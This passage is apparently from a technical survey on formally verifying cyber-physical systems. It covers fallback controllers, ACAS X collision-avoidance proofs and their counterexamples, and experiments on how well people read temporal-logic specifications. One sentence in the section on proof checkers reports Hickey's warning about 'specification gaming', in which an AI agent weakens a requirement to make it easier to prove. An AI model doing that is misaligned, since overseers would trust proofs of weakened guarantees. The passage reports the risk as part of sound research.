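Timing errors are harder to notice. The crude acceleration rule is safe if the controller runs every 0.1 seconds. If a busy processor runs it only every 0.2 seconds, the car can cross the line even though the proof and the code are both correct. A car that accelerates from 20 metres per second with 43 metres left will have 39 metres left when the controller next runs, but it will need 41.6 metres to stop, so it will cross the line at about 5 metres per second.

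Sometimes nobody *discharges* an assumption, meaning nobody shows it to be true. For example, the controller's proof may assume that the brakes always slow the car by at least 5 metres per second each second. The brake supplier may guarantee this only below a certain temperature, and no other component may come with a guarantee that the temperature stays below that limit. For each assumption, the engineers need a matching guarantee, a monitor, or measurements that support it.

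A decision module can also trigger the fallback too late. Suppose it checks only whether the car could stop if it braked now. At 20 metres per second with 41 metres left, the car could stop, so the module allows another tenth of a second of acceleration. The car then has 39 metres left but needs 40.8 to stop.

Even a prompt switch may fail, because the fallback's proof often relies on the model that the monitor has just found to be wrong. If the monitor detects that the brakes provide only 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres instead of 40. The margin must allow for the weakest brakes the fallback may have to use.

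The fallback also needs working hardware and software. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and that the baseline controller and decision module must run correctly. An operating system crash could stop all three.

### What to prove about the link

A complete argument needs a precise mapping between the states of the two models, including units and the age of each reading. It must show that the simple model allows everything the real controller can do, and that the contracts rely on each other only in sound ways. It must also show that the fallback works from every state where the monitor might trigger it, even after the longest possible delay and with the largest permitted deviation.

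The link also includes the monitor's own code. Rounding errors can make a computer accept a reading that narrowly fails the formula. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this by storing each value as a range that contains the true number and accepting a reading only if the whole range passes. They left the translation from formula to machine code for later work. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs from a dL model to an executable program, using three theorem provers, and tested the result on an ordinary robot. The main remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings fit the model, which monitors check during operation.

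### One language or several?

If both models are in the same language, the link between them can be a theorem in that language. Prebet and Platzer's logic can express the claims that a controller is safe, that a second controller refines it, and that the second controller is therefore safe. KeYmaera X's small core can check all three, so users don't have to trust a separate translator.

Engineers already use specialised languages with good tools. *A Systematic Literature Review on Model-driven Engineering for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes projects that translate models from Simulink, a common engineering tool, into timed automata so that the model checker UPPAAL can verify them. Other projects translate models from a design language into executable code. *From Timed Automata to Go* generates code from timed automata and adds monitoring, because the code may have to work with older,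 unverified software.

Translating a model between languages can change its meaning. For instance, dL and HCSP stop continuous motion under different rules. Linking five languages directly in both directions also takes 20 translators, while going through a common language takes ten. But proofs in a common language as expressive as ARIA's proposed foundation would be harder to automate.

It seems best to state claims that pass between components in a common language with a small, trusted checker, and to let specialised tools do the searching and optimising. The car's simulator does not need a verified translation if a monitor checks every command from the tuned controller. But if engineers also use the simulator to justify the assumption that the brakes always decelerate the car by at least 5 metres per second squared, the safety proof depends on the simulator, and they must show that it models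 braking accurately.

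## How was the ACAS X collision avoidance system modelled and verified?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and advises them how fast to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started it to replace TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already carried. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr). Most of the proofs concern the airliner version.

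ACAS X is designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The aircraft that carries the system (the *ownship*) is therefore surrounded by a flat cylinder that the other aircraft (the *intruder*) must stay outside.

The system can issue 16 advisories, all about vertical speed. For example, "climb 1,500" means the pilot should climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and "do not climb" permits only level flight or descent. If no action is needed, the output is "clear of conflict". Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne* that the designers wanted to avoid collisions while interrupting pilots as little as possible, and that no system can do both perfectly.

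### A table of scores

The advice comes from a large table, whose design Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out. They modelled an encounter as an MDP, with probabilities for how the two aircraft might move with and without an advisory. A near collision has a large negative reward and an advisory has a small one. The table gives each advisory *a* a score in each state *s* on a grid:

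score(*s*, *a*) = reward(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max score(*s*′, *a*′)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, *T* is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the next advisory *a*′. *Dynamic programming* solves this equation by calculating the scores for the end of an encounter first, then using them to calculate the scores one step earlier, and so on.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory a penalty of one. If an advisory would reduce the risk of a near collision from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is 10 points without the advisory and 2 with it, so the system issues it. For a more distant intruder, the advisory might reduce the risk from 0.04 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The expected penalty is then 0.4 points without the advisory and 1.1 with it, so the system waits, which means an optimal table allows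 some risk by design.

The scores also depend on the model of the pilot. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* warns that earlier logic assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same way, and that safety can suffer when real pilots don't. A more detailed model needs a much larger grid, which *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* identifies as a weakness of the method.

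*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) notes that noisy sensors leave aircraft positions and speeds uncertain. For drones, *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues) used an MDP for sensors that locate the intruder precisely and a POMDP for those that don't. ACAS X compromises by keeping several weighted estimates of the state, looking up the scores for each, and averaging them.

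For example, the intruder might be above the ownship with probability 0.7 and below it with probability 0.3. If "climb" scores −50 in the first case and −2 in the second, its probability-weighted average is −35.6. If "descend" has these scores reversed, its average is −16.4, so ACAS X ranks it above "climb". This method never chooses an action to learn more about the state, but that matters little here because the sensors keep tracking the intruder whichever way the pilot flies.

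### Why researchers did not verify the table directly

Jeannin and colleagues wanted to use dL because an encounter combines discrete advisories with continuous flight. However, the table divides a five-dimensional state space into 29,212,664 regions, and ACAS X interpolates between stored scores within each one. A dL proof about the table would have to cover all these regions every time the controller runs. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) puts the number of cases at half a trillion or more.

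Other researchers had simulated many encounters or applied a probabilistic model checker to a Markov decision process based on the design. Simulations cover only finitely many encounters, and Jeannin and colleagues note that the model's discrete steps introduce errors into the model-checking results.

It was also impossible to prove that ACAS X always prevents near collisions, because no advisory can help when two aircraft are already too close to get out of each other's way. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents any near collision. They proved these regions correct in dL without reference to the table, then checked whether the table's advice stays within them.

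### A safe region for one climb advisory

Suppose the ownship and the intruder are flying level and directly towards each other. They are *r* feet apart horizontally, closing at *u* feet per second, and the intruder is *h* feet higher. The ownship receives "climb 1,500", which means a climb of at least 25 feet per second. Under the FAA's design assumptions, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared) or more. For now, suppose the pilot reacts at once.

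1. The slowest permitted climb takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 25 feet per second, and the ownship gains 39 feet in that time. After *t* seconds in total, it has gained 25*t* − 39 feet. Any pilot who follows the advisory is at this height or higher.
2. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after (*r* − 500)/*u* seconds.
3. The ownship never descends, so it is lowest at the start of this dangerous period. If it is more than 100 feet above the intruder then, it stays that far above.

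If the dangerous period starts after the first 3.1 seconds, the advisory is therefore safe when

*h* < 25(*r* − 500)/*u* − 139.

With *r* = 12,500 and *u* = 800, the dangerous period starts after 15 seconds, and the advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 236 feet above the ownship. The safe region excludes intruders far above the ownship because a pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires and could collide with them.

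The result is very sensitive to the pilot's response. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity during that time, then in the worst case the ownship is descending at 32 feet per second when the pilot starts to comply. After 15 seconds it is only about 50 feet above its starting height, so the advisory is provably safe only if the intruder began about 50 feet below it.

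### Proving the regions correct

Jeannin and colleagues wrote each region in two ways. The *implicit* version follows the definition closely and requires that, for every moment and every point on the slowest permitted path, the intruder is far enough away to the side or below. The *explicit* version has no "for all" and instead splits the region into cases, with an inequality for each, like the one above. The implicit version made the safety proof easier, and the explicit version made it quick to check the table. An early attempt to prove safety directly from the explicit version was much harder.

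In the dL model, the system can repeatedly keep its current advisory or choose any new one whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot can choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and both aircraft then fly for any length of time. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision occurs in this model. The accelerations, speeds and puck size are symbols in the proof, so it still holds if a later version of ACAS X uses different numbers.

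The proof also covers aircraft that meet at an angle. If neither turns, their relative horizontal motion is a straight line, and the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a smaller puck. For instance, if the intruder's path passes 300 feet to one side of the ownship, the puck's radius becomes √(500² − 300²), or 400 feet.

These results hold only if the intruder keeps the same speed, direction, and rate of climb or descent. The ownship can change its vertical speed but cannot turn or change its horizontal speed. The model has only one intruder, which does not react, although real intruders may carry their own collision avoidance system. Under the FAA's design assumptions, the pilot responds within five seconds to a first advisory and within three seconds to a strengthened one.

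### What the comparison found

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked every point on the grid of run 13, then the latest version of ACAS X for airliners. The grid has 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 states of the previous advisory, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles, for a total of 648,591,384,375 points. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another advisory passed.

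With a three-second delay, 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples. The other 97.7 per cent included points where no advisory passed, so not all of them were safe.

In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changes course, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the ownship gains about another 155 feet. The intruder descends about 1,110 feet in the 22 seconds before the aircraft meet, and they pass with only 67 feet between them vertically. So the advice causes a near collision that would not otherwise have happened.

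Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve those estimates. The developers had also found a similar case through simulation, independently of the proof.

The designers regarded many of the other counterexamples as false alarms. The safety condition required an advisory to work even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary.

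Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining a *safeable* advisory, which is either already safe or leaves time for a later advisory to make it safe. To check whether an advisory was safeable, they calculated the highest and lowest paths the ownship could take under it. If the first advisory was to climb, they tested whether a stronger climb advisory would work from the lowest path, or whether a reversal would work from the highest. If it was to descend, they swapped the two paths.

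| Comparison | Grid points checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, pilot reacts at once | 649 billion | 15.6 billion |
| 2015, three-second delay | 649 billion | 15.2 billion |
| 2016, first advisory must be safe forever | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| 2016, system may correct the first advisory | 649 billion | 32 to 899 million |

The ranges for 2016 come from different assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. Allowing a correction reduced the counterexamples to no more than 0.14 per cent of the points, so the designers had far fewer cases that might be real problems.

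In one of these remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, with a closing speed of only 90 feet per second. The table advises the ownship to maintain its current descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent advisory in ACAS X is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to escape in time. If the pilot takes five seconds to comply with the first advisory and can comply with a second only two seconds later, no correction prevents a near collision. An initial advisory of "do not descend" or "climb 1,500" would have prevented it.

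### What the comparison could not establish

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because it checks only the grid points. Interpolation between grid points can select an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, advisory B scores 0 and 10, and advisory C scores 6 at both. Halfway between the two points, A and B each score 5 and C scores 6, so ACAS X chooses C, although it is not the best at either point.

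The comparison also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft and left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close. The researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but some safe situations do not meet them, so not every counterexample leads to a near collision.

The 2015 paper suggested three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories when they compute the table, or do so in flight. They could also add a monitor, like those of ModelPlex, to check each advisory before the pilot hears it and replace it if necessary. The monitor has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but it adds another component to the system.

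### Intruders that manoeuvre

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is least reliable when a collision is likely, because a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching may well change course. Cleaveland and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by using dGL to model the encounter as a game between the two pilots. They proved seven models safe. In three of them the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in one it can change how fast the aircraft close horizontally.

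Suppose the intruder can accelerate up or down at up to *c*. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship has to choose its own acceleration first. The winning strategy is to add *c* to the acceleration that the advisory requires. If the advisory requires *g*/4, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *c* is *g*/8, the ownship accelerates at 3*g*/8. Their relative acceleration is then at least *g*/4 whatever the intruder does, so the original safe region still applies.

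The researchers needed a new region for an intruder that can change the horizontal closing speed. This region covers every speed from zero to a stated maximum, but the intruder still cannot turn round and chase the ownship.

The 2016 proof covers every pilot who complies with the advisory, but the game proofs show only that the ownship's pilot has a safe response. A pilot who complies with the minimum acceleration may still be unsafe if the intruder moves the wrong way.

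The strategy in the simplest game with vertical manoeuvres is also unrealistic over long periods. Once the ownship reaches the required relative speed, it keeps accelerating at *c* in case the intruder does too. At an eighth of gravity, this adds about 4,800 feet per minute to its vertical speed in 20 seconds, close to the top of the range that Jeannin and colleagues consider typical. Later models avoid this by letting the ownship adjust whenever the relative speed leaves a target range.

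In a game, the modeller also has to decide which player makes each choice. If the ownship chose the advisory, the proof would show only that *some* advisory in the safe region works. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore let the opposing player choose it, so the theorem covers every advisory that passes the test.

The proof took 163 steps when the intruder flies straight and the advisory must be safe forever, and KeYmaera X checked it in 18 seconds. Allowing vertical manoeuvres and a later correction raised this to 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. Much of the human work went into simplifying the arithmetic. Cleaveland and colleagues left the combination of horizontal manoeuvres and later corrections for future work.

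### Reducing the proof effort

In *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) automated the step from the implicit region to the explicit one. Seen from the side, the puck is a rectangle moving along a path, and its corners trace most of the boundary of the area it sweeps. If the ownship moves from left to right, descending and then climbing, the lower boundary follows the rectangle's bottom left corner on the way down, its bottom edge at the lowest point, and its bottom right corner on the way up. The program finds where the boundary changes from one corner to another and writes down the inequalities. It also checks the whole rectangle at these points, because the corners alone would miss a small part of the danger area.

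The original KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, while the new program produced the explicit region in 0.57 seconds. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the program does not prove the dL model safe and does not yet output a proof that a theorem prover can check. Kheterpal and colleagues also found that a standard quantifier-elimination tool needed only 1.1 seconds for the same ACAS X region, although Jeannin and colleagues had thought this approach impractical. The new method has a clearer advantage for a drone that flies along a circular arc, where it took 45 seconds and the standard tool had not finished after eight hours.

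Another tedious part of the original work was replacing the implicit region with the explicit one inside the dL model. The two are equivalent only under certain conditions, such as a non-negative closing speed, and the test the researchers had to replace is inside a loop. KeYmaera X's ordinary replacement rule requires the two formulas to be equivalent in every state, so they had to transfer the safety proof to the explicit version by hand, which took more than 200 proof commands.

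In 2026, Prebet and Platzer reduced this to 16 using their logic of refinement. Their method needs a proof that the conditions still hold whenever the program reaches the test, which is easy here because most of the conditions concern constants. The new proof establishes the same theorem, but a designer who changes the model can now repeat this step with much less work.

### Neural networks in place of the table

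Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the ACAS X tables, which saves memory and computing time. The best-known examples are for ACAS Xu, which advises drones to turn left or right. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 safety-related properties that others have verified for these networks. One is that the network issues no alert if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Researchers have also proved that small changes in certain inputs do not change the advice. The networks are now a standard benchmark for verification tools.

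These results cover a single decision by the network, so each property can hold while a series of reasonable-looking turns still leads to a collision. To rule this out, a proof must cover the *closed loop*, in which the advice changes the aircraft's path and the new position determines the next piece of advice.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the closed loop for an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks and found that collisions could occur even with perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight. In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer analysed networks for vertical advisories. They derived a specification for the network from safe regions proved in dL, so proving that the network meets this specification also proves that the closed loop is safe. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others they mapped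 where the networks give unsafe advice.

### Why the method suited ACAS X

The ACAS X work shows that researchers can learn a lot about a controller that is too complicated to verify directly. Only the probabilistic model can weigh safety against unnecessary alerts. The dL proof covers continuous motion and every permitted pilot response, which the probabilistic model's grid cannot. Neither model had to contain the other, because the safe regions can be used to test any advisory, whether it comes from a table or a neural network.

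Several features of ACAS X made it unusually easy to model and verify. Aviation authorities had already reduced the safety requirement to two distances. Under the model's assumptions, aircraft follow straight lines and parabolas, which real arithmetic can describe exactly, and a three-dimensional encounter reduces to two dimensions. There are only 16 advisories. The table is huge but finite, and a claim about all future paths can be checked by testing whether the present state lies in a safe region, so a cluster of ten computers could check the whole grid in about eight days. The researchers also worked closely with the system's developers, who explained which counterexamples were false alarms and corrected some of the others.

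A self-driving car in a city has few of these advantages. It must handle many road users at once, their paths are much harder to describe, and nobody has agreed on two numbers that define safe driving. Even for ACAS X, the proofs cover the safe regions, and the comparison showed that the table's advice falls outside them at some points. The published work does not prove the safety of the complete system, which includes noisy sensors, interpolation and in-flight adjustments.

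## Can people read and check formal models and specifications?

In the ACAS X comparison, a computer found the counterexamples, but the system's designers had to recognise that many were false alarms caused by an overly strict safety condition. Every verification project depends on human judgements like this, because a verifier can't determine whether a specification matches what people wanted or whether a model resembles the world. Experiments with readers give little support to the claim, often made by researchers, that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret.

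"Interpreting" a specification can involve at least four abilities. Suppose an engineer wants a car to keep a gap of at least five metres for its whole trip and writes G[0,60] (gap ≥ 5).

| Ability | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Reading the symbols | Knowing that G[0,60] means "at every moment of the next 60 seconds" |
| Predicting behaviour | Working out that a car can satisfy the formula and crash after 61 seconds |
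| Spotting a wrong specification | Realising that the engineer wanted to rule out that crash |
| Judging whether the model fits the world | Finding out that the model measures the gap from the windscreen instead of the bumper |

### Checking a specification by eye

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can spot wrong specifications. They showed 62 adults capture-the-flag grids, each with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited how the blue team could move. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Each participant judged 30 of the 60 cases, choosing one of three answers for each: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

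On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 specifications correctly, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, more than the average participant. The test was also stricter than a simple choice between good and bad, because participants who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit.

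The task was also hard because a specification is valid only if *every* plan it allows wins, and a player who can stay still or move in four directions has almost ten million possible ten-step routes. Participants were in effect doing model checking by hand. A computer could have done it for them, but only because the researchers had chosen a goal that is easy to formalise. When a requirement exists only in somebody's head, a person has to do at least part of the check.

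Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but Siu and colleagues detected no effect of format or complexity on accuracy. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so longer ones could still be harder. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28).

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. This bias towards approving is dangerous in a safety review, where the reviewer's main job is to find the specifications that allow an accident. Participants were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so confidence was little help in identifying errors. The 13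 who knew formal methods best were very confident in both.

The same paper surveys 25 publications from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three cited social science research that supported the claim, but none built that research into its method, and none tested whether anyone besides its authors could interpret the specifications.

### Does showing your work help?

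In a follow-up experiment in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 adults to judge ten specifications each, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some participants had to support their answers by drawing routes that met the specification. They needed three routes that won the game to call it valid, or one that lost to call it invalid. For one group, software checked whether each route met the specification.

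| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent because a guess now had a one-in-two chance of being right.

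The routes also show how well people could predict behaviour. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to meet. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than people who rejected it. This makes sense because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one, and one losing route is enough to make the specification invalid.

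Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards approving, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. Siu and colleagues saw signs of it in their reanalysis of an earlier study of LTL, and report that research on another specification language also found it. The bias may therefore depend on the task.

Even without the bias, 65 per cent accuracy makes for a weak safety check. Suppose 10 of 100 specifications are wrong, and a reviewer judges correct and wrong ones with equal accuracy. On average, the reviewer approves 58.5 correct specifications and 3.5 wrong ones, so almost 6 per cent of the approved specifications are still wrong. The reviewer also rejects 31.5 correct ones, which somebody then has to examine again.

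### Misreading short formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL). Two of the team had earlier attended a talk that made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. The team tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, mostly on formulas with only a few operators.

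| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating LTL into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translating English into LTL | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Students often misread "until". The formula *waits* U *clear* requires a car to wait until a junction is clear, and also requires the junction to become clear eventually. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 showed signs of thinking that an "until" formula allows the first part to continue forever. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always" (G). Without G, for example, the rule G (*waits* → F *yields*) applies only to pedestrians who are waiting at the first moment of the trip.

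Another mistake is easy to make even for an expert. Suppose a car must sound its horn exactly once. A natural attempt is

F (*horn* ∧ X G ¬*horn*),

which seems to mean "eventually the horn sounds, and after that it never sounds again". But a car that sounds its horn three times also satisfies this formula, because the third time meets the condition. A correct version is ¬*horn* U (*horn* ∧ X G ¬*horn*), which also requires silence before that moment. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made the equivalent mistake with a red light.

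A second reviewer may not catch such errors, because many people share the same misconceptions. If half of all readers misunderstand "until" in the same way, two randomly chosen reviewers will both do so about a quarter of the time.

Siu and colleagues also summarise research on readers of Z, an older specification language. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about specifications and sometimes applied habits from everyday language, especially when a specification referred to familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In 2014, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results for students on a specification course. The students were right about symbols 89 per cent of the time, but about logical implications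 only 79 per cent of the time and about incomplete operations 63 per cent.

### Why ratings are higher than test scores

In one study, people gave specifications written by AI high marks. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) used two language models to turn Canadian food-safety rules into Gherkin, a semi-formal language of "given, when, then" scenarios. Ten students with relevant training rated 60 specifications, with two students rating each one. All the clarity ratings were in the top two of five categories, as were 95 per cent of the relevance ratings and 94 per cent of the completeness ratings.

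Hassani and colleagues note that these ratings are subjective, since they had no reference specifications to compare with. The written comments were more critical, with 64 of 105 pointing out possible problems, including missing clauses and invented requirements. In one case, the law requires inspectors to calculate the quantity of a liquid as if it were at 20 °C, but the specification required the system to refuse any measurement unless the liquid was actually at 20 °C.

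In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs to rate specifications of 14 functions without knowing who or what had written them. Specifications from the researchers' tool, SpecSyn, averaged 4.07 out of 5 for how well they captured the program's purpose, compared with 3.95 for human-written references and 3.92 for another AI tool, SpecGen. The differences were not significant. But on the full set of 50 programs, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, SpecSyn's output covered only 76 per cent of the reference statements and SpecGen's only 60 per cent. The 14 functions may have been easier than the rest, so this doesn't prove that the raters missed anything, but it does show that high ratings are weak evidence of completeness.

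People can rate a specification as clear and still misunderstand it. In the first STL experiment, participants preferred English text but did not judge it any more accurately. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because a reader has to know what should be there. A better test than ratings would be to put known errors into specifications and count how many reviewers find them.

### Is a richer language easier to read?

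A richer language can make a model shorter and closer to how engineers think about the system. A restricted language has fewer constructs to learn but may need awkward encodings. In GR(1), for example, a reader has to work out why a condition on an added variable means the same as "whenever a passenger calls, the bus eventually comes".

Some evidence favours richer languages. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compares standard LTL over finite runs with a hierarchical version that divides a long task into levels. Twenty people with scientific or technical backgrounds answered questions about a robot arm that sorts blocks. They got 86.3 per cent right with the hierarchical version and 65.0 per cent with the standard one, and answered faster with the hierarchical version. The researchers excluded people with low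 scores, so the result applies only to readers who already had some grasp of the logic.

The horn example supports the same conclusion. LTL has very few temporal operators, which is partly why "exactly once" needs a nested formula that experts get wrong. Greenman and colleagues suggest that new languages could include an operator that applies to the *first* moment something happens.

Extra features can also lead to new mistakes. Some students used Electrum, a modelling language in which "next" was written as "after" and a space between two conditions meant "and". To describe a red light that turns off one step after it is on, some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they might in English. Electrum accepted this without a warning but interpreted it as "Red, and next not Red". Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" in a later course, which seemed to help. The board that oversees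 Alloy, the language Electrum extends, agreed to stop treating spaces as "and".

The number of constructs therefore seems to matter less than whether they match the way people divide up a task. But these studies concern requirements, and none tests whether readers understand a hybrid model better than a timed automaton or a finite table of the same system.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the choice by writing two versions of a specification, as the ACAS X researchers did when they defined their safe regions both implicitly and explicitly. Once a prover has shown that the two versions are equivalent, a reviewer needs to read only the clearer one.

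### What a small proof checker leaves to people

Advocates of formal verification can reply that people don't need to understand a proof if they trust the small program that checks it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes organising software development around this idea. AI agents would write the code and the proofs, a small checker would check the proofs, and people would review only the specification. In Hickey's illustrative example, a reviewer reads 15 lines of specification and skips 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof.

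This is a strong argument about proofs. In the car example in differential dynamic logic, a reviewer could ignore the invariant, the algebra and the proof steps, because a mistake in any of them would make the proof fail. But the reviewer would still have to read the starting conditions, the safety claim and the whole hybrid program, including the equations of motion. The misprinted condition in Platzer's survey stops the car from ever accelerating, and even a perfect proof checker would accept it.

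A proof checker also makes specification errors matter more, because nobody reads the code that might have revealed them. Hickey accepts this and lists "specification gaming", in which an agent weakens a requirement to make it easier to prove, as a serious risk. For a system that acts in the physical world, people also have to check the world model. None of the reader experiments tested this, because the researchers told participants the rules of the game, including that the red players never move. A real reviewer would have to check whether the red players really never move, which requires knowledge of the system more than knowledge of logic.

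### Remedies

Some checks can find faulty specifications automatically. A *vacuity check* looks for requirements that hold trivially, for example because their assumptions contradict each other. Hickey would require a proof that at least one case satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantee. A *mutation check* puts deliberate bugs into a program and checks whether the proof then fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak.

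The faulty horn formula passes a vacuity check because a car that sounds its horn once satisfies it. A mutation check would expose the mistake if one of the altered cars sounded its horn twice, since that car would also satisfy the formula. SpecSyn, which uses altered programs to find and strengthen weak specifications, provides some evidence that this approach works. Without this stage, its coverage of the reference statements fell from 76 to 63 per cent. But SpecSyn's specifications describe what a program already does, so if the program is wrong, a strong specification may just record the error.

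Hickey already uses both kinds of check on a public collection of proofs but does not report how many wrong specifications they catch. Greenman and colleagues warn that a specification can pass checks like these and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. Ordinary counterexamples have a similar limit, since they appear only when the system violates the specification and so don't reveal a mistake that both contain.

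Counterexamples helped in the ACAS X project because the designers could judge a specific encounter without reading the logic. Hurley and colleagues suggest deliberately generating specific cases for reviewers to judge, using runs that only just satisfy a specification, but they have not tested this. For the gap requirement, such a run could show a car that crashes after 61 seconds.

Structured interfaces can also help people without training. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people who had never studied logic used such an interface to build and interpret formal queries about an agent's behaviour. Their success rates were significantly above the researchers' threshold on every question, although some had trouble with constraints. This result does not contradict the STL experiments, because finding behaviour that matches a description is easier than judging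 everything a specification allows.

Another approach is to explain formulas in plain language. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks language models to explain how each part of a formula corresponds to the original requirement, and discusses software that draws formulas as timelines. The timelines have an advantage because they are drawn from the formula itself, whereas a language model that writes a faulty formula may explain what the formula was supposed to mean, which would make the error harder to find.

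Reviewers could also choose between specifications instead of approving a single one, as Siu and colleagues suggest to counter the bias towards approving. This suits requirements in English, which often have several reasonable but non-equivalent translations, as *LTLGuard* (2026) found. A computer can then look for a run that satisfies one translation but not another. For the two horn formulas, it could show a trip on which the horn sounds twice and ask whether this is acceptable. The answer rules out one formula without the person having to read either. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a method of this kind, in which a person only labels example runs and answers questions in ordinary language. A study with human users has not yet been done.

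## How far does AI reduce the cost of models and proofs?

Language models can now find many of the proofs in expressive logics that used to require experts. They are less reliable at writing models and specifications, where a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in meaning.

### Proofs about hybrid games

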